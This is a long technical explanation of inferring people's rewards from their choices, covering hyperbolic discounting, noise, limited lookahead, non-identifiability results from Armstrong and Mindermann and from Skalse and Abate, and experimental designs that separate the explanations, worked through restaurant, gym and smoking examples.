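Alice's walk has two explanations in the model: she is naive, or her choices are very noisy. A rough count on the textbook's map shows that one walk can't settle which is right. Someone who picked a direction at random at each junction, but never turned back, would follow Alice's path one time in twelve, or 8.3%. If the two rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, a naive planner with k = 2 would follow it for 8.6% of the possible pairs. These figures are so close that the observer's conclusion depends on how likely each explanation seemed beforehand.

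If Alice took the same path on three days, the odds would shift to about 150 to 1 in favour of temptation. Random choice would produce those three walks with a probability of 1 in 1,728. The naive planner's probability would still be 8.6%, because the rewards that lead it down that path once do so every day.

One example in the paper combines three episodes. The same person eats donuts in the first and third, and takes Beth's detour to the cafe in the second. One of the maps has a closed road. Evans and colleagues report a posterior probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that this person prefers the cafe, despite the two donut choices.

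A model without time inconsistency leads to the opposite inference, that the person prefers donuts, and can account for the trip to the cafe only as noise. With that much noise, the model predicts little about what the person will do next.

The figure of 0.59 is modest because, if both rewards have the same prior, three episodes have moved the odds only from even to about 1.4 to 1. It is also an average over different explanations, and it rises if the observer initially thinks high noise less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of preferring the cafe is 95% if temptation explains the donuts and 35% if noise does. An observer who ends up giving temptation a probability of 40% and noise 60% arrives at 59%. If the same observer had started with half the odds on noise, the same walks would have led to 69%.

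### How the options in the prior change the answer

Widening the set of planners an observer considers can matter more than changing the probabilities assigned to them. The textbook compares two observers of someone with ten days to finish a task. Doing the work has a utility of −1, each day of waiting has a utility of −0.1, and the reward for finishing is unknown. The first observer assumes a noisy planner who doesn't discount. The second also allows naive hyperbolic discounting. With eight possible rewards, five noise levels and five values of the discount rate k, the first observer considers 40 agents and the second 200.

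The person waits day after day. With two days left, the first observer is almost certain that they don't care enough to do the work, and gives them a 0.5% chance of doing it at the last minute. The second gives them about 20%. Then the person does the work. The first observer has to conclude that the reward was large all along and that the person is extremely erratic, because they passed up a good option so many times. The second also raises its estimate of the reward, but hardly changes its estimate of how erratic they are.

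A coarse grid can also distort the posterior in this example. Without noise, only four of the 40 combinations of reward and k produce the delay followed by the work: a reward of 4 with k = 2, and rewards of 6, 7 and 8 with k = 4. A reward of 3.5 with k = 1.5 would also produce it, but neither value is on the grid. The posterior may therefore appear to rule out moderate discounting only because of how the grid points are spaced.

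The textbook applies the same comparison to limited lookahead. An agent chooses between an option that always gives chocolate and one that gives either champagne every time or nothing every time. It values champagne at 20 and thinks there is a 30% chance that the second option gives champagne. The agent takes the chocolate.

If the agent has ten trials and plans for all of them, chocolate must be worth more than 16.2 to it, because trying the other option once would reveal whether champagne was available for the remaining nine. If it considers only the current trial, the threshold is 6. The textbook's prior gives this shortest lookahead a probability of 40%. Ignoring noise, an observer who assumes full planning would estimate the value of chocolate at about 20, and one who allows a short lookahead would estimate it at about 15. With only two trials, both would estimate about 15, because a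 short lookahead would miss at most one later trial.

### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues tested their model against human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice, the options were that the donuts tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, or that the cafe was too far. People rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

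This supports the idea that people recognise naive and sophisticated behaviour, but the experiment's design made that behaviour easier to recognise. The earlier episodes had weakened the explanation that Alice simply preferred donuts, and the instructions had excluded false beliefs. The model can't represent one alternative explanation, a wish for variety, because its rewards don't depend on what the person ate the day before.

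The second experiment gave participants no earlier episodes to go on, allowed that the walker might be misinformed, and asked for explanations in their own words. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk, on a map where the two donut shops could differ in quality, and 40 explained Beth's, with the noodle shop closed. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". This time, false beliefs and plain preferences scored higher than temptation, both among the people and in the model.

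This is because temptation requires a narrow range of rewards. The model scores an explanation by the probability it gives to the observed walk, averaged over all the rewards the prior allows. On the textbook's map, someone who thinks D1 is closed will take Alice's path whenever they prefer donuts to the cafe, which is true of half of all pairs of rewards. Someone who prefers D2 to D1 will take it if they also prefer D2 to the cafe, which is true two thirds of the time. The naive planner with k = 2 took it only 8.6% of the time. An explanation that fits the data for only a few rewards scores lower than one that fits for many, even if both can fit perfectly.

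These scores don't account for how common each explanation is. If people give in to temptation far more often than they overlook a nearby shop, temptation could still be the more probable explanation of Alice's walk. Evans and colleagues also report that the model and the people agreed on the three highest-scoring categories, but this is a weak test of the model because there were only four categories, one of which was "other".

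In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and judged whether the person preferred the cafe or the donuts. The paper reports that 54% (±7 percentage points) chose the cafe, and compares this with the model's 0.59. The interval of 47% to 61% includes 50%, so the experiment doesn't show that most people would choose the cafe.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported 7 points. If each person gave one answer, 54% means 27 people out of 50, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 14 points. Seven points would be one standard error. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would produce 27 or more heads about a third of the time.

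The comparison with 0.59 also mixes two different quantities, since the 54% is a share of people and the 0.59 is a degree of belief. If all 50 people had thought there was a 59% chance that the walker preferred the cafe, and each had given the likelier answer, 100% would have chosen the cafe. The two numbers should match only if people choose each answer with a probability equal to their degree of belief in it.

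The experiment is better evidence against the simpler theory that people assume others value most what they choose most. If that theory were right, nearly everyone should have said donuts, and about half did not. The names of the restaurants may have influenced even this result, because people know that donuts are tempting and that a vegetarian cafe is somewhere people feel they ought to go. The model starts without that knowledge. Repeating the experiment with the names swapped would show how much of the inference comes from the walks.

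### Human judgement as the standard

Evans and colleagues justify the comparison by arguing that people are experts at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. This is reasonable for a choice like where to eat lunch. If an observer concluded from Alice's walk that she dislikes the cafe, most people would think the observer had missed something. A method that can't reproduce such everyday inferences is unlikely to do well on harder ones.

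But agreement with people shows only that the model's inferences match theirs. Alice and Beth are fictional, so there is no fact about what they really want against which to check the model or the participants. If people are too ready to see temptation, a model that matches their judgements will be too. This standard is also hardest to apply to unfamiliar or complicated decisions, which people can't easily judge and where the method would be most useful. The paper gives two priorities for further work, developing alternatives to human judgement and applying the method to more realistic problems.

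One alternative is to ask the people whose choices the model explains. A project summary from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funded the research, describes a plan to test the algorithms on real-world data and compare the algorithms' inferences with people's judgements of their own preferences. Unlike Alice, these people would have real preferences to report, but their reports could also be wrong, as the smokers' forecasts of their own abstinence were.

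Another way to test the program is to simulate agents with known rewards and check whether it recovers them. This can reveal a faulty program or a grid that is too coarse, but not whether real people plan like any of the simulated agents.

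## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Even with a correct program, a fine grid and unlimited observations, many pairs of reward and planner would fit the behaviour equally well. The number of such pairs depends on what the observer assumes about the planner, and if the observer assumes nothing, behaviour gives no information about the reward.

### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, so limited data is not a problem. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner fits the policy together with that reward function. The proof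 is to choose the planner that returns π whatever the reward is.

The smallest example has one choice. A person prefers either smoking or abstaining, and either smokes or abstains, so there are four possible planners.

| Planner | If the person prefers smoking | If the person prefers abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Does what they prefer | Smokes | Abstains |
| Does the opposite | Abstains | Smokes |
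| Always smokes | Smokes | Smokes |
| Always abstains | Abstains | Abstains |

Two of the four planners lead to smoking if the person prefers smoking, and two do if the person prefers abstaining. An observer who initially considers all four equally likely, and then sees the person smoke, learns something about the planner but nothing about the preference. The same holds for any finite number of rewards and policies, because the share of all possible planners that map a given reward to a given policy is always the same. The likelihood is therefore equal for every reward, and the posterior over rewards equals the prior.

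Anyone who wants to help a person can do badly if they don't know the person's reward. Suppose an assistant must either buy the person's cigarettes or hide them, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. The wrong choice loses 2 compared with the right one, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average, whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result, which Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, that whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half the maximum possible loss.

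An observer who knows that an agent plans perfectly can remove most of the ambiguity about its reward by watching it in enough different environments. This doesn't work when the planner is unknown. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that responds to any reward function R as p would respond to −R. Then −p with the reward −R behaves exactly like p with the reward R, in every environment. For example, someone who loves cigarettes and pursues what they love would buy the same cigarettes as someone who hates them and pursues what they hate.

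### Simplicity as a tiebreaker

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this would pick out the sensible pair, meaning the one that matches our own judgements of what people want and where they go wrong. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and they consider three pairs that nobody would call sensible:

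- a planner that follows π regardless, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of those rewards

Whichever fitting pair has the shortest program, running its planner on its reward gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of these three pairs. None of the three therefore needs a program much longer than the shortest. Reversing a pair, from p and R to −p and −R, also adds very little code. For example, a planner that finds the best option with argmax can be reversed by replacing argmax with argmin.

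The other half of their argument is a conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than these three. They give three reasons. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so the pair has to contain many choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. And after centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from mistakes.

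These reasons are not decisive. The sensible pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, which is also very complex. The pair contains information that the policy lacks, but that doesn't make its program longer. For example, a few rewards and a value of k generate a full set of choices for every restaurant map. If people do have goals and planning limits, describing them might be the most compact way to predict what people do, and the three odd pairs would then be slightly longer.

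This reply does not rule out the reversed pair. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all, the reversed pair takes only a few more symbols to write. That small difference might favour one pair, but it depends on the programming language, which is a poor basis for deciding whether someone loves cigarettes or hates them.

### What it takes to exclude the odd planners

A more direct reply is to exclude such planners. The family of planners used by Evans and colleagues has none that ignores its reward, except the one with α = 0, which chooses at random. It also has no reversed planners, because α can't be negative. Allowing negative α would let them back in, since changing the signs of both α and every reward leaves α × Q unchanged.

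Requiring α to be positive therefore assumes that people are more likely to do something if they value it more. Almost everyone would accept this, but observing behaviour cannot support it over the reversed account, which predicts the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative". They conclude that people must share them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational and could not have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

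The greedy pair is harder to exclude because the family includes a greedy planner, the one with a lookahead of n = 0. If each action's reward is (1/α) × log π(a | s), this planner reproduces any policy π that gives every action a nonzero probability. On this account, someone who buys gym memberships and doesn't use them would enjoy buying memberships, dislike exercise and never think ahead.

The observer has to restrict the possible rewards as well as the possible planners. In the restaurant examples, rewards come only from restaurants, so a planner with n = 0 would have no reason to prefer one street to another until it was next to a restaurant. This is why Alice's and Beth's routes are informative. If the observer allowed each street to have its own reward, Beth might simply like the side street.

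The restriction on planners doesn't have to be a specific formula. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. In one version, the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss, relative to the best it could have done, shrinks towards zero. In the other, the learner's choices approach the Boltzmann rule over time. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and show that other guarantees are impossible, so even a reasonable restriction may not be enough.

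### Noise, delay and belief

Within the family, the first ambiguity is between noise and the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving α leaves the policy unchanged. This holds for long plans as well as single choices. At the last step, Q is just the reward, so α × Q is the same as before. The Boltzmann rule depends only on α × Q, so the choices are the same too. One step earlier, the planner expects those same choices, so Q has again doubled and α × Q is again unchanged. The same argument applies to every earlier step. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust write in terms of Q/σ, doubling both the rewards and the scale of the preference shocks also leaves the policy unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, includes this trade-off among the reasons that rewards are not unique.

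Someone who smokes on 95% of evenings may value the cigarette at 3 with precision α = 1, or at 1 with α = 3. We therefore can't conclude that they want it more than someone who smokes on 73% of evenings, who may value it just as much but choose less precisely. We can still infer from the choices how one difference in reward compares with another for the same person.

A bounded prior can hide this trade-off. If the data fix α × R at 3 and the prior allows rewards only up to 10, the posterior will rule out every α below 0.3. This limit on the noise comes from the prior's bound, though it may appear to come from the data. To fix the scale, the observer needs a reward of known size, such as a sum of money.

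Behaviour also cannot separate discounting from reward when the delay is fixed. A reward R that always arrives t steps after the choice affects that choice only through the product D(t) × R, where D is the true discount function. An observer who assumes a different function, D′, can fit the behaviour equally well with a reward of R × D(t)/D′(t). For example, the smoker's bad morning could be worth −3 at full weight or −6 at half weight. With hyperbolic discounting, it could be worth −3 × (1 + k) for any k, which is −30 at k = 9.

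If the product is 0, the range is wider still. Either the smoker doesn't mind the morning, or their lookahead stops before it. In the second case the morning could be worth −6 or −6 million, and observing more evenings would not narrow this down.

The decision at the gym's front desk has the same problem. A hyperbolic planner with k = 1 and rewards of −1, −16 and 30 values the three steps at −1, −8 and 10. Someone who gives every step full weight and has rewards of −1, −8 and 10 will make the same decision at the desk. They differ only inside the gym, where each remaining reward is one step closer and exercising is worth −1 to the hyperbolic planner and 2 to the other. An observer can tell them apart by seeing the same reward at more than one delay.

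Beliefs enter the same product. A bad morning worth −6 that the smoker gives full weight, but only a 50% chance, also comes to −3. With an evening reward of 4, all the evenings together reveal a single number:

α × (4 + probability of a bad morning × D(1) × reward of a bad morning)

Rawat and Rust describe the general problem that choices alone cannot determine the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs together. The observer has to supply what the choices do not determine.

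### When the planner is known

The reward is still ambiguous even if the observer knows the planner completely, including α, D(t), and whether it is naive or sophisticated. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the Boltzmann rule depends only on differences between action values in a state. Adding the same amount to all of those values therefore leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

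For exponential discounting, a simple formula generates rewards that have this effect:

R′ = R + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Changing the reward in this way is called potential shaping. The amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state cancels, after discounting, the amount added when it entered. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an observer who knows γ and how the environment works can identify the reward only up to such a change.

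Skalse and Abate extend this to other discount functions. Two reward functions differ by naive potential shaping if, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the naive planner's value for every action by the same amount. Sophisticated potential shaping is defined the same way, using the sophisticated planner's values. Skalse and Abate prove that the policy of a naive planner with Boltzmann noise determines the reward up to naive potential shaping and no further, and that the equivalent result holds for the sophisticated planner.

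We can construct the tied rewards for these versions by working backwards, though there is no simple formula for them. We choose a shift for the states just before the end and change their rewards to match. We then go back one step, choose another shift, and set the rewards there to compensate for what the planner expects next. This method doesn't work for the resolute planner, whose values depend on time as well as state but whose reward doesn't depend on time.

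The gym problem has five rewards: two at the desk, two inside the gym and one for the benefits. It has three states, so the rewards can be shifted in three independent ways without changing behaviour. Behaviour can therefore determine only two numbers, how much better buying seems than going home and how much better exercising seems than going home. The table gives three reward functions that produce the same two numbers in a naive hyperbolic planner with k = 1. Going home from the desk is worth 0 in all three.

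| Reward function | Buy | Exercise | Go home from the gym | Benefits | Best plan if every step has full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 0 | 30 | Buy and exercise |
| Loan | 19 | −56 | −40 | 30 | Go home at once |
| Immediate | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Buy, then go home |

With all three, buying seems better than going home by 1, and exercising seems worse by 1. At α = 1, the person buys a membership 73% of the time, and a member exercises 27% of the time. The three also give the same probabilities as each other at every other α. But an adviser who used these rewards to work out what a patient, consistent planner should do would reach three different recommendations, which together cover every possible plan.

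The "loan" rewards add 20 to buying and subtract 40 from everything a member can do inside the gym. At the desk, the member gives the 40 a weight of 1/2, so it cancels the added 20. Inside the gym, both options fall by the same amount. The member's choices therefore stay the same, and this holds for sophisticated and resolute planners too.

The "immediate" rewards fit the behaviour only if the planner is naive. At the desk, a naive planner expects to exercise, which adds 2 to the value of buying under the original rewards. Under the "immediate" rewards, the expectation adds nothing, but the reward for buying is 2 higher. A sophisticated planner doesn't expect to exercise, so it would buy 27% of the time with the original rewards but 73% of the time with the "immediate" ones. Which rewards fit the behaviour equally well therefore depends on the type of planner the observer assumes.

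*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows how adding a constraint selects a single reward function from each set that fits the behaviour equally well. In the gym problem, we could set the rewards for going home and for the benefits to 0, which gives the "immediate" rewards that would also fit a greedy planner with n = 0. This does not affect predictions of what the person will do in the same gym, but the rewards no longer include their reason for wanting a membership.

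### Learning from one planner, advising another

Skalse and Abate's Theorems 8 and 9 concern how often this problem arises in episodic environments, which always end within a fixed number of steps. In both theorems, an observer learns a reward from an agent with discount function D₁ and uses it to compute the policy of a planner with discount function D₂. The agent and the planner can each be naive, sophisticated or resolute, with any positive α.

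Theorem 8 applies if D₁ and D₂ differ at any delay that could occur in an environment with the given number of states. In some such environment, every reward function can then be replaced by another that leaves the observed agent's behaviour unchanged but changes the second planner's. The proof uses an environment where the agent can either leave at once or start down a long corridor. Suppose we add 10 to the reward for leaving and 30 to a reward two steps along the corridor. For a hyperbolic agent with k = 1, both options improve by 10. For an exponential agent with γ = 1/2, leaving improves by 10 and the corridor by only 7.5.

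Theorem 9 covers nearly all episodic environments, but it requires the two discount functions to differ at the first step (D₁(1) ≠ D₂(1)). The environment must also have at least one state, other than the terminal state, that the agent can make more or less likely to come next. The gym is such a state, because the agent reaches it by buying a membership. The proof uses the same construction as the "loan" rewards.

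The second part of each theorem concerns the best action rather than the exact probabilities. Under Theorem 9, if D₁(1) differs from γ, a large enough loan gives the twins different optimal policies for an exponential planner with that γ. In the gym example, a loan of 10 would reduce the undiscounted value of buying and exercising from 13 to 3, and a loan of 20 would reduce it to −7.

A reward learned from a hyperbolic agent may therefore give the wrong policy for a consistent one. A reward learned from an agent with γ = 0.9 can also give the wrong policy for a planner with γ = 0.5, but a planner with γ = 0.9 can safely use it in the same environment, because potential shaping leaves that planner's best policy unchanged. There is generally no consistent planner that can do this with a reward learned from a hyperbolic agent. For example, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 and a consistent planner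 with γ = 1/2 discount the first step equally, so Theorem 9 doesn't apply, but they discount the second differently, so Theorem 8 does.

The theorems prove that the twins exist, but a twin can still be implausible. Most people would find it absurd that going home is worth 0 from the front desk and −40 from inside the gym, and a sensible prior would give that possibility very little weight. With such a prior, the observer can recover something close to the original rewards, but only by using what they already know about gyms.

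### Foresight that looks like impatience

Even an observer who had determined both R and D(t) would not know why the agent gives distant rewards less weight. The agent may care less about the future, or it may be unable to foresee it clearly. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes an agent that is perfectly patient but has to estimate what future events will be like.

It works like the sampling planner whose simulations had an error variance of w × t, while true rewards varied with variance v, and whose estimates shrank hyperbolically with distance. The shrinkage follows from Bayes' rule. The agent combines its signal x, the simulated reward, with μ, the average reward of events of that kind, and weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. If both distributions are normal, the weight on the signal is

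D(t) = (1/wt) / (1/v + 1/wt) = v/(v + wt) = 1/(1 + kt), where k = w/v

and the agent's best estimate of the reward is μ + D(t) × (x − μ). The errors cancel out on average, so the average estimate of an event with a true reward of u is μ + D(t) × (u − μ), or simply D(t) × u if μ = 0. Here k has nothing to do with impatience. It measures how quickly forecasts get worse, compared with how much events vary.

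Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. The reward is −2 for steering around it and −4 for hitting it. Most potholes are small, and the reward for hitting one has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. From a distance, the driver gets a noisy signal of the reward for hitting this one. The noise has a variance of 9, so the driver gives the signal a weight of 1/10. The average estimate is therefore −1 + (−3)/10 = −1.3. A driver with that estimate prefers hitting the pothole to steering around it, so they stay on course. We wouldn't conclude that they are indifferent to damage to their car a few seconds from now.

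Forecast errors can also imitate other discount functions D(t), if their variance at delay t is v × (1/D(t) − 1). A present bias of b = 1/2 with γ = 1 requires an error variance of v for every delayed reward. A limited lookahead requires perfect forecasts up to step n and useless ones after it. Exponential discounting with γ = 1/2 requires variances of v, 3v, 7v and so on, more than doubling at every step. Gabaix and Laibson consider such rapid growth implausible, so their theory favours hyperbolic discounting.

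They also imagine a "confused social scientist" who assumes that these agents discount the future and estimates the discount function from their choices. With enough data, the scientist recovers D(t) exactly, even though none of the agents discounts the future.

The imitation is less exact when μ isn't 0, because estimates then shrink towards μ rather than 0. If μ = 1, an event worth 1/2 looks better the further away it is. If μ = 1 and k = 0.1, an event worth −1 looks attractive, on average, when it is more than ten steps away. No ordinary discount function produces either effect. Gabaix and Laibson argue that μ will often be close to 0, partly because good and bad events are both common and partly because people may judge events against what they expected.

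These agents also change their minds as hyperbolic discounters do. Suppose they choose between a reward of 2 and a reward of 3 one step later, with μ = 0 and v = w = 1. When the earlier reward is two steps away, 45% of agents choose it. When it is immediate, 84% do. Their preferences are the same in both cases, but they can now see the earlier reward without noise, while their estimate of the later one is still noisy.

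Gabaix and Laibson predict that such agents will never pay for commitment, because they expect to know more later than they know now and so have no reason to restrict their later choices. The sophisticated planner at the gym, by contrast, would accept a penalty in return for a contract that made it exercise. A willingness to pay for commitment is therefore evidence against this explanation. But a refusal to pay doesn't support it over naive hyperbolic discounting, since the naive planner also reverses its choices and sees no need for a contract. Gabaix and Laibson report that most experiments find only a weak demand for commitment, which fits both explanations.

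Some evidence favours imperfect foresight over a fixed time preference. In a study by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden (2015), monkeys choosing between abstract rewards on a screen seemed to discount the future by 10% per second. When the same monkeys faced a similar choice presented as foraging, they discounted very little. If the monkeys simply cared less about later rewards, they should have been impatient in both tasks.

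The distinction matters to anyone acting on the inferred reward. If D(t) reflects poor foresight, better information would remove it, and an adviser should give later rewards their full weight, but if it reflects what the person cares about, doing so would override their preferences. For smokers, the explanation may depend on which harm we consider. Gabaix and Laibson predict that people discount less in situations they know well. Someone who has smoked every evening for years has had thousands of bad mornings to learn from, so poor foresight is an unlikely reason for ignoring the next one. Poor foresight better explains ignoring lung disease, which most smokers have never experienced.

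## Choosing observations that separate the parameters

When two explanations predict the same behaviour in one situation, an observer can look for another where their predictions differ. An experimenter can often create such a situation, while an economist working from existing records usually has to find one. A few observations from it can help tell the explanations apart, even if thousands from the first situation can't.

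### Three explanations for an unsold membership

Suppose someone has come to the gym's front desk many times and has usually gone home without buying a membership. The observer considers three explanations:

- They are a sophisticated hyperbolic planner with k = 1.
- They have a lookahead of n = 1.
- They give every step its full weight, but the benefits of exercise are worth only 10 to them instead of 30.

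Under each explanation, the person expects they would go home from the gym without exercising, so buying a membership is worth −1 and going home from the desk is worth 0. If α = 1 and the person imagines their later choices without noise, they go home from the desk with probability 0.731 under all three explanations.

The observer could give the person a free membership and watch what they do inside the gym. The observer could also offer them a binding package at the desk that includes the membership and obliges them to exercise. The sophisticated planner values this package at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. The planner with n = 1 counts the exercise but not its benefits, so they value the package at −17. The patient person values it at −1 − 16 + 10 = −7.

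| Explanation | Goes home from the desk | Exercises, if given a membership | Accepts the binding package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, hyperbolic | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Lookahead n = 1 | 0.731 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| Patient, benefits worth 10 | 0.731 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 |

The observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third. Whether or not the person buys at the desk, their choice is equally likely under all three explanations, so even a hundred visits leave the probabilities unchanged. Then the person receives a free membership and goes home without exercising. A week later, they return to the desk and accept the binding package.

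| Explanation | At first | After 100 visits to the desk | After going home from the gym | After accepting the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, hyperbolic | 33.3% | 33.3% | 42.3% | 99.8% |
| Lookahead n = 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.00005% | almost 0 |
| Patient, benefits worth 10 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 57.7% | 0.2% |

A single evening inside the gym rules out the short-lookahead explanation, because a planner with n = 1 would have seen the benefits from there and exercised. It hardly distinguishes the other two explanations, which both predict that the person will probably go home. The person's response to the package does distinguish them, and a refusal would have raised the probability of the patient explanation to 84%.

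The observer can also work out in advance which test is likely to be more informative. The usual measure is how much a test is expected to reduce uncertainty, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely answers. Three equally likely explanations leave 1.58 bits of uncertainty. On average, the free membership reduces this by 0.70 bits, the package by 0.52 bits, and another visit to the desk does not reduce it at all.

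The claim that repeated visits add no information depends on how the observer models noise in imagined choices. If the sophisticated planner expects slips, it goes home from the desk with probability 0.61 instead of 0.731. About 90 visits would then make the data, on average, 20 times more probable under one explanation than under the other. But this evidence would depend on whether the program models the planner as expecting slips, and few observers have a good reason to choose either option.

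Neither new test can distinguish the original rewards from the "loan" rewards, which add 20 to buying a membership and subtract 40 from everything a member can do inside the gym. A sophisticated planner with the loan rewards values the package at 19 − 56/2 + 30/3, which is 1 again, and also exercises 27% of the time. The observer has to change the delays to tell the two sets of rewards apart. If the person must decide about the package one step before it begins, it is worth −1/2 − 16/3 + 30/4 = 1.67 under the original rewards and 19/2 − 56/3 + 30/4 = −1.67 under the loan rewards. The person then accepts with probability 0.84 under the original rewards and 0.16 under the loan rewards.

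### One reward at several delays

The simplest way to measure a discount function is to keep the rewards the same and vary only the delay. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after a delay of t steps. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds of waiting, which are the logarithm of the probability of waiting divided by the probability of not waiting, are

α × (2 × D(t) − 1)

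At a delay of 0, D(t) is 1 by definition, so the log-odds equal α. Choices at each other delay then reveal D(t) at that delay, so the observer doesn't have to assume a formula for it. If α = 2 and the person is a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the log-odds are 2 at delay 0, 0 at delay 1 and −1 at delay 3.

An exponential discounter with γ = 1/2 would produce the same choices at delays 0 and 1. At delay 3, however, its D(t) would be 1/8 instead of 1/4, and its log-odds of waiting would be −1.5. It would wait 18% of the time at this delay, compared with 27% for the hyperbolic discounter.

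This difference is hard to detect. The Bayes factor here is the probability of the data under hyperbolic discounting divided by their probability under exponential discounting. If the person is hyperbolic, each choice at delay 3 raises the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor by an average of 0.0226. A Bayes factor of 20 has a logarithm of 3.0, so reaching it takes about 130 choices. Even after that many choices, the data would favour the exponential discounter about 12% of the time.

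Choosing better rewards reduces the number of choices needed far more than lengthening the delay does. With the same two rewards, a delay of 4 would still require more than 120 choices. If the observer instead offers 1.5 now or 8 after three steps, the log-odds of waiting are 2 × (8/4 − 1.5) = 1 for the hyperbolic discounter and 2 × (8/8 − 1.5) = −1 for the exponential one. They wait 73% and 27% of the time, respectively, so about seven choices are enough to tell them apart. The larger delayed reward widens the gap between the two discounted values, and the immediate reward of 1.5 lies between those values, 2 and 1, so the two agents tend to choose differently.

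These calculations assume that the observer knows the size of the rewards. If not, three delays aren't enough to tell the hyperbolic discounter from an exponential one. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.37 also produces log-odds of 2, 0 and −1 if the delayed reward is worth 2.7 times the immediate one to it, rather than twice as much. A fourth delay of seven steps would separate them, with log-odds of −1.5 for the hyperbolic discounter and −1.15 for the exponential one. Using sums of money as rewards avoids part of the problem, but only if the observer knows how reward grows with money.

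### Exclusion restrictions

Economists can rarely choose the delays, so they look in ordinary life for a variable that changes a person's future without changing what the person gets now. The assumption that an observed variable does this is called an exclusion restriction.

One example is Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance program. In the years that Amy Finkelstein and colleagues studied, patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their annual total was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who thinks only of the present will cut back after reaching $2,510, while one who looks ahead will start earlier, because each prescription brings the expensive range closer. The exclusion restriction is that a given drug has the same price and benefit for the patient at $1,000 of spending as at $2,400. The price is the same, but people who have already spent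 $2,400 may be sicker and need the drug more.

In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) work out what such a restriction can reveal about an exponential discounter. As is usual in economics, they fix the noise at α = 1 and set the reward for one reference action, such as going home, to 0 in every state. This assumption rules out the loan rewards, which make going home worth −40 inside the gym.

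The method compares two states in which an action brings the same immediate reward but leads to different futures. The log-odds of taking that action over the reference action depend on the immediate reward and on γ times the value of the future. Subtracting one state's log-odds from the other's cancels the immediate reward.

The observer also needs to know how good those futures are, and later choices supply this. In the economists' model, −log P(reference action) is the amount by which having a choice in a state is better than having to take the reference action there. Someone who takes the reference action 50% of the time gains 0.69 from having a choice, and someone who takes it 90% of the time gains only 0.11. Adding up these gains over future steps gives

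difference in log-odds = γ × m₁ + γ² × m₂ + γ³ × m₃ + …

where the data determine every m. The only unknown is γ, so it might seem that the equation must identify it. But an equation with several powers of γ can have several solutions. Suppose that m₁ = 1, m₂ = −1 and the rest are 0, so the action adds 1 tomorrow and takes 1 away the day after. If the observed difference in log-odds is 0.21, then γ could be 0.3 or 0.7. At 0.3, the person cares little about either day. At 0.7, they care about both, and most of the gain and loss cancel out.

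Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions, in which a person takes an action 50% of the time in one state and 49% of the time in another. Someone who largely ignores the future (γ = 0.34) and someone who gives it almost full weight (γ = 0.95) could both produce exactly this difference, each with a different reward function.

They prove that the solutions are always separate points, never a continuous range, unless the restriction carries no information at all. Only finitely many of them lie below any limit short of 1, such as 0.99. In some problems there is only one:

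- If the reference action wipes out the effects of earlier choices, every term after the first disappears. Replacing a bus engine does this, because it resets the mileage to zero.
- If taking the reference action ρ times in a row is needed to wipe them out, there are at most ρ solutions.
- If every term has the same sign, the right-hand side always rises or always falls with γ, and so matches the data only once.

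A simplified model of women's decisions to work illustrates the last case. Working gives a novice or a learner a reward of −0.5 and an experienced worker a reward of 0.5. A learner who works has a 75% chance of becoming experienced, and one who stays at home may fall back to being a novice. Learners work 56% of the time and novices 44%. Since both get the same immediate reward for working, the difference must come from future rewards, and only γ = 0.8 explains it.

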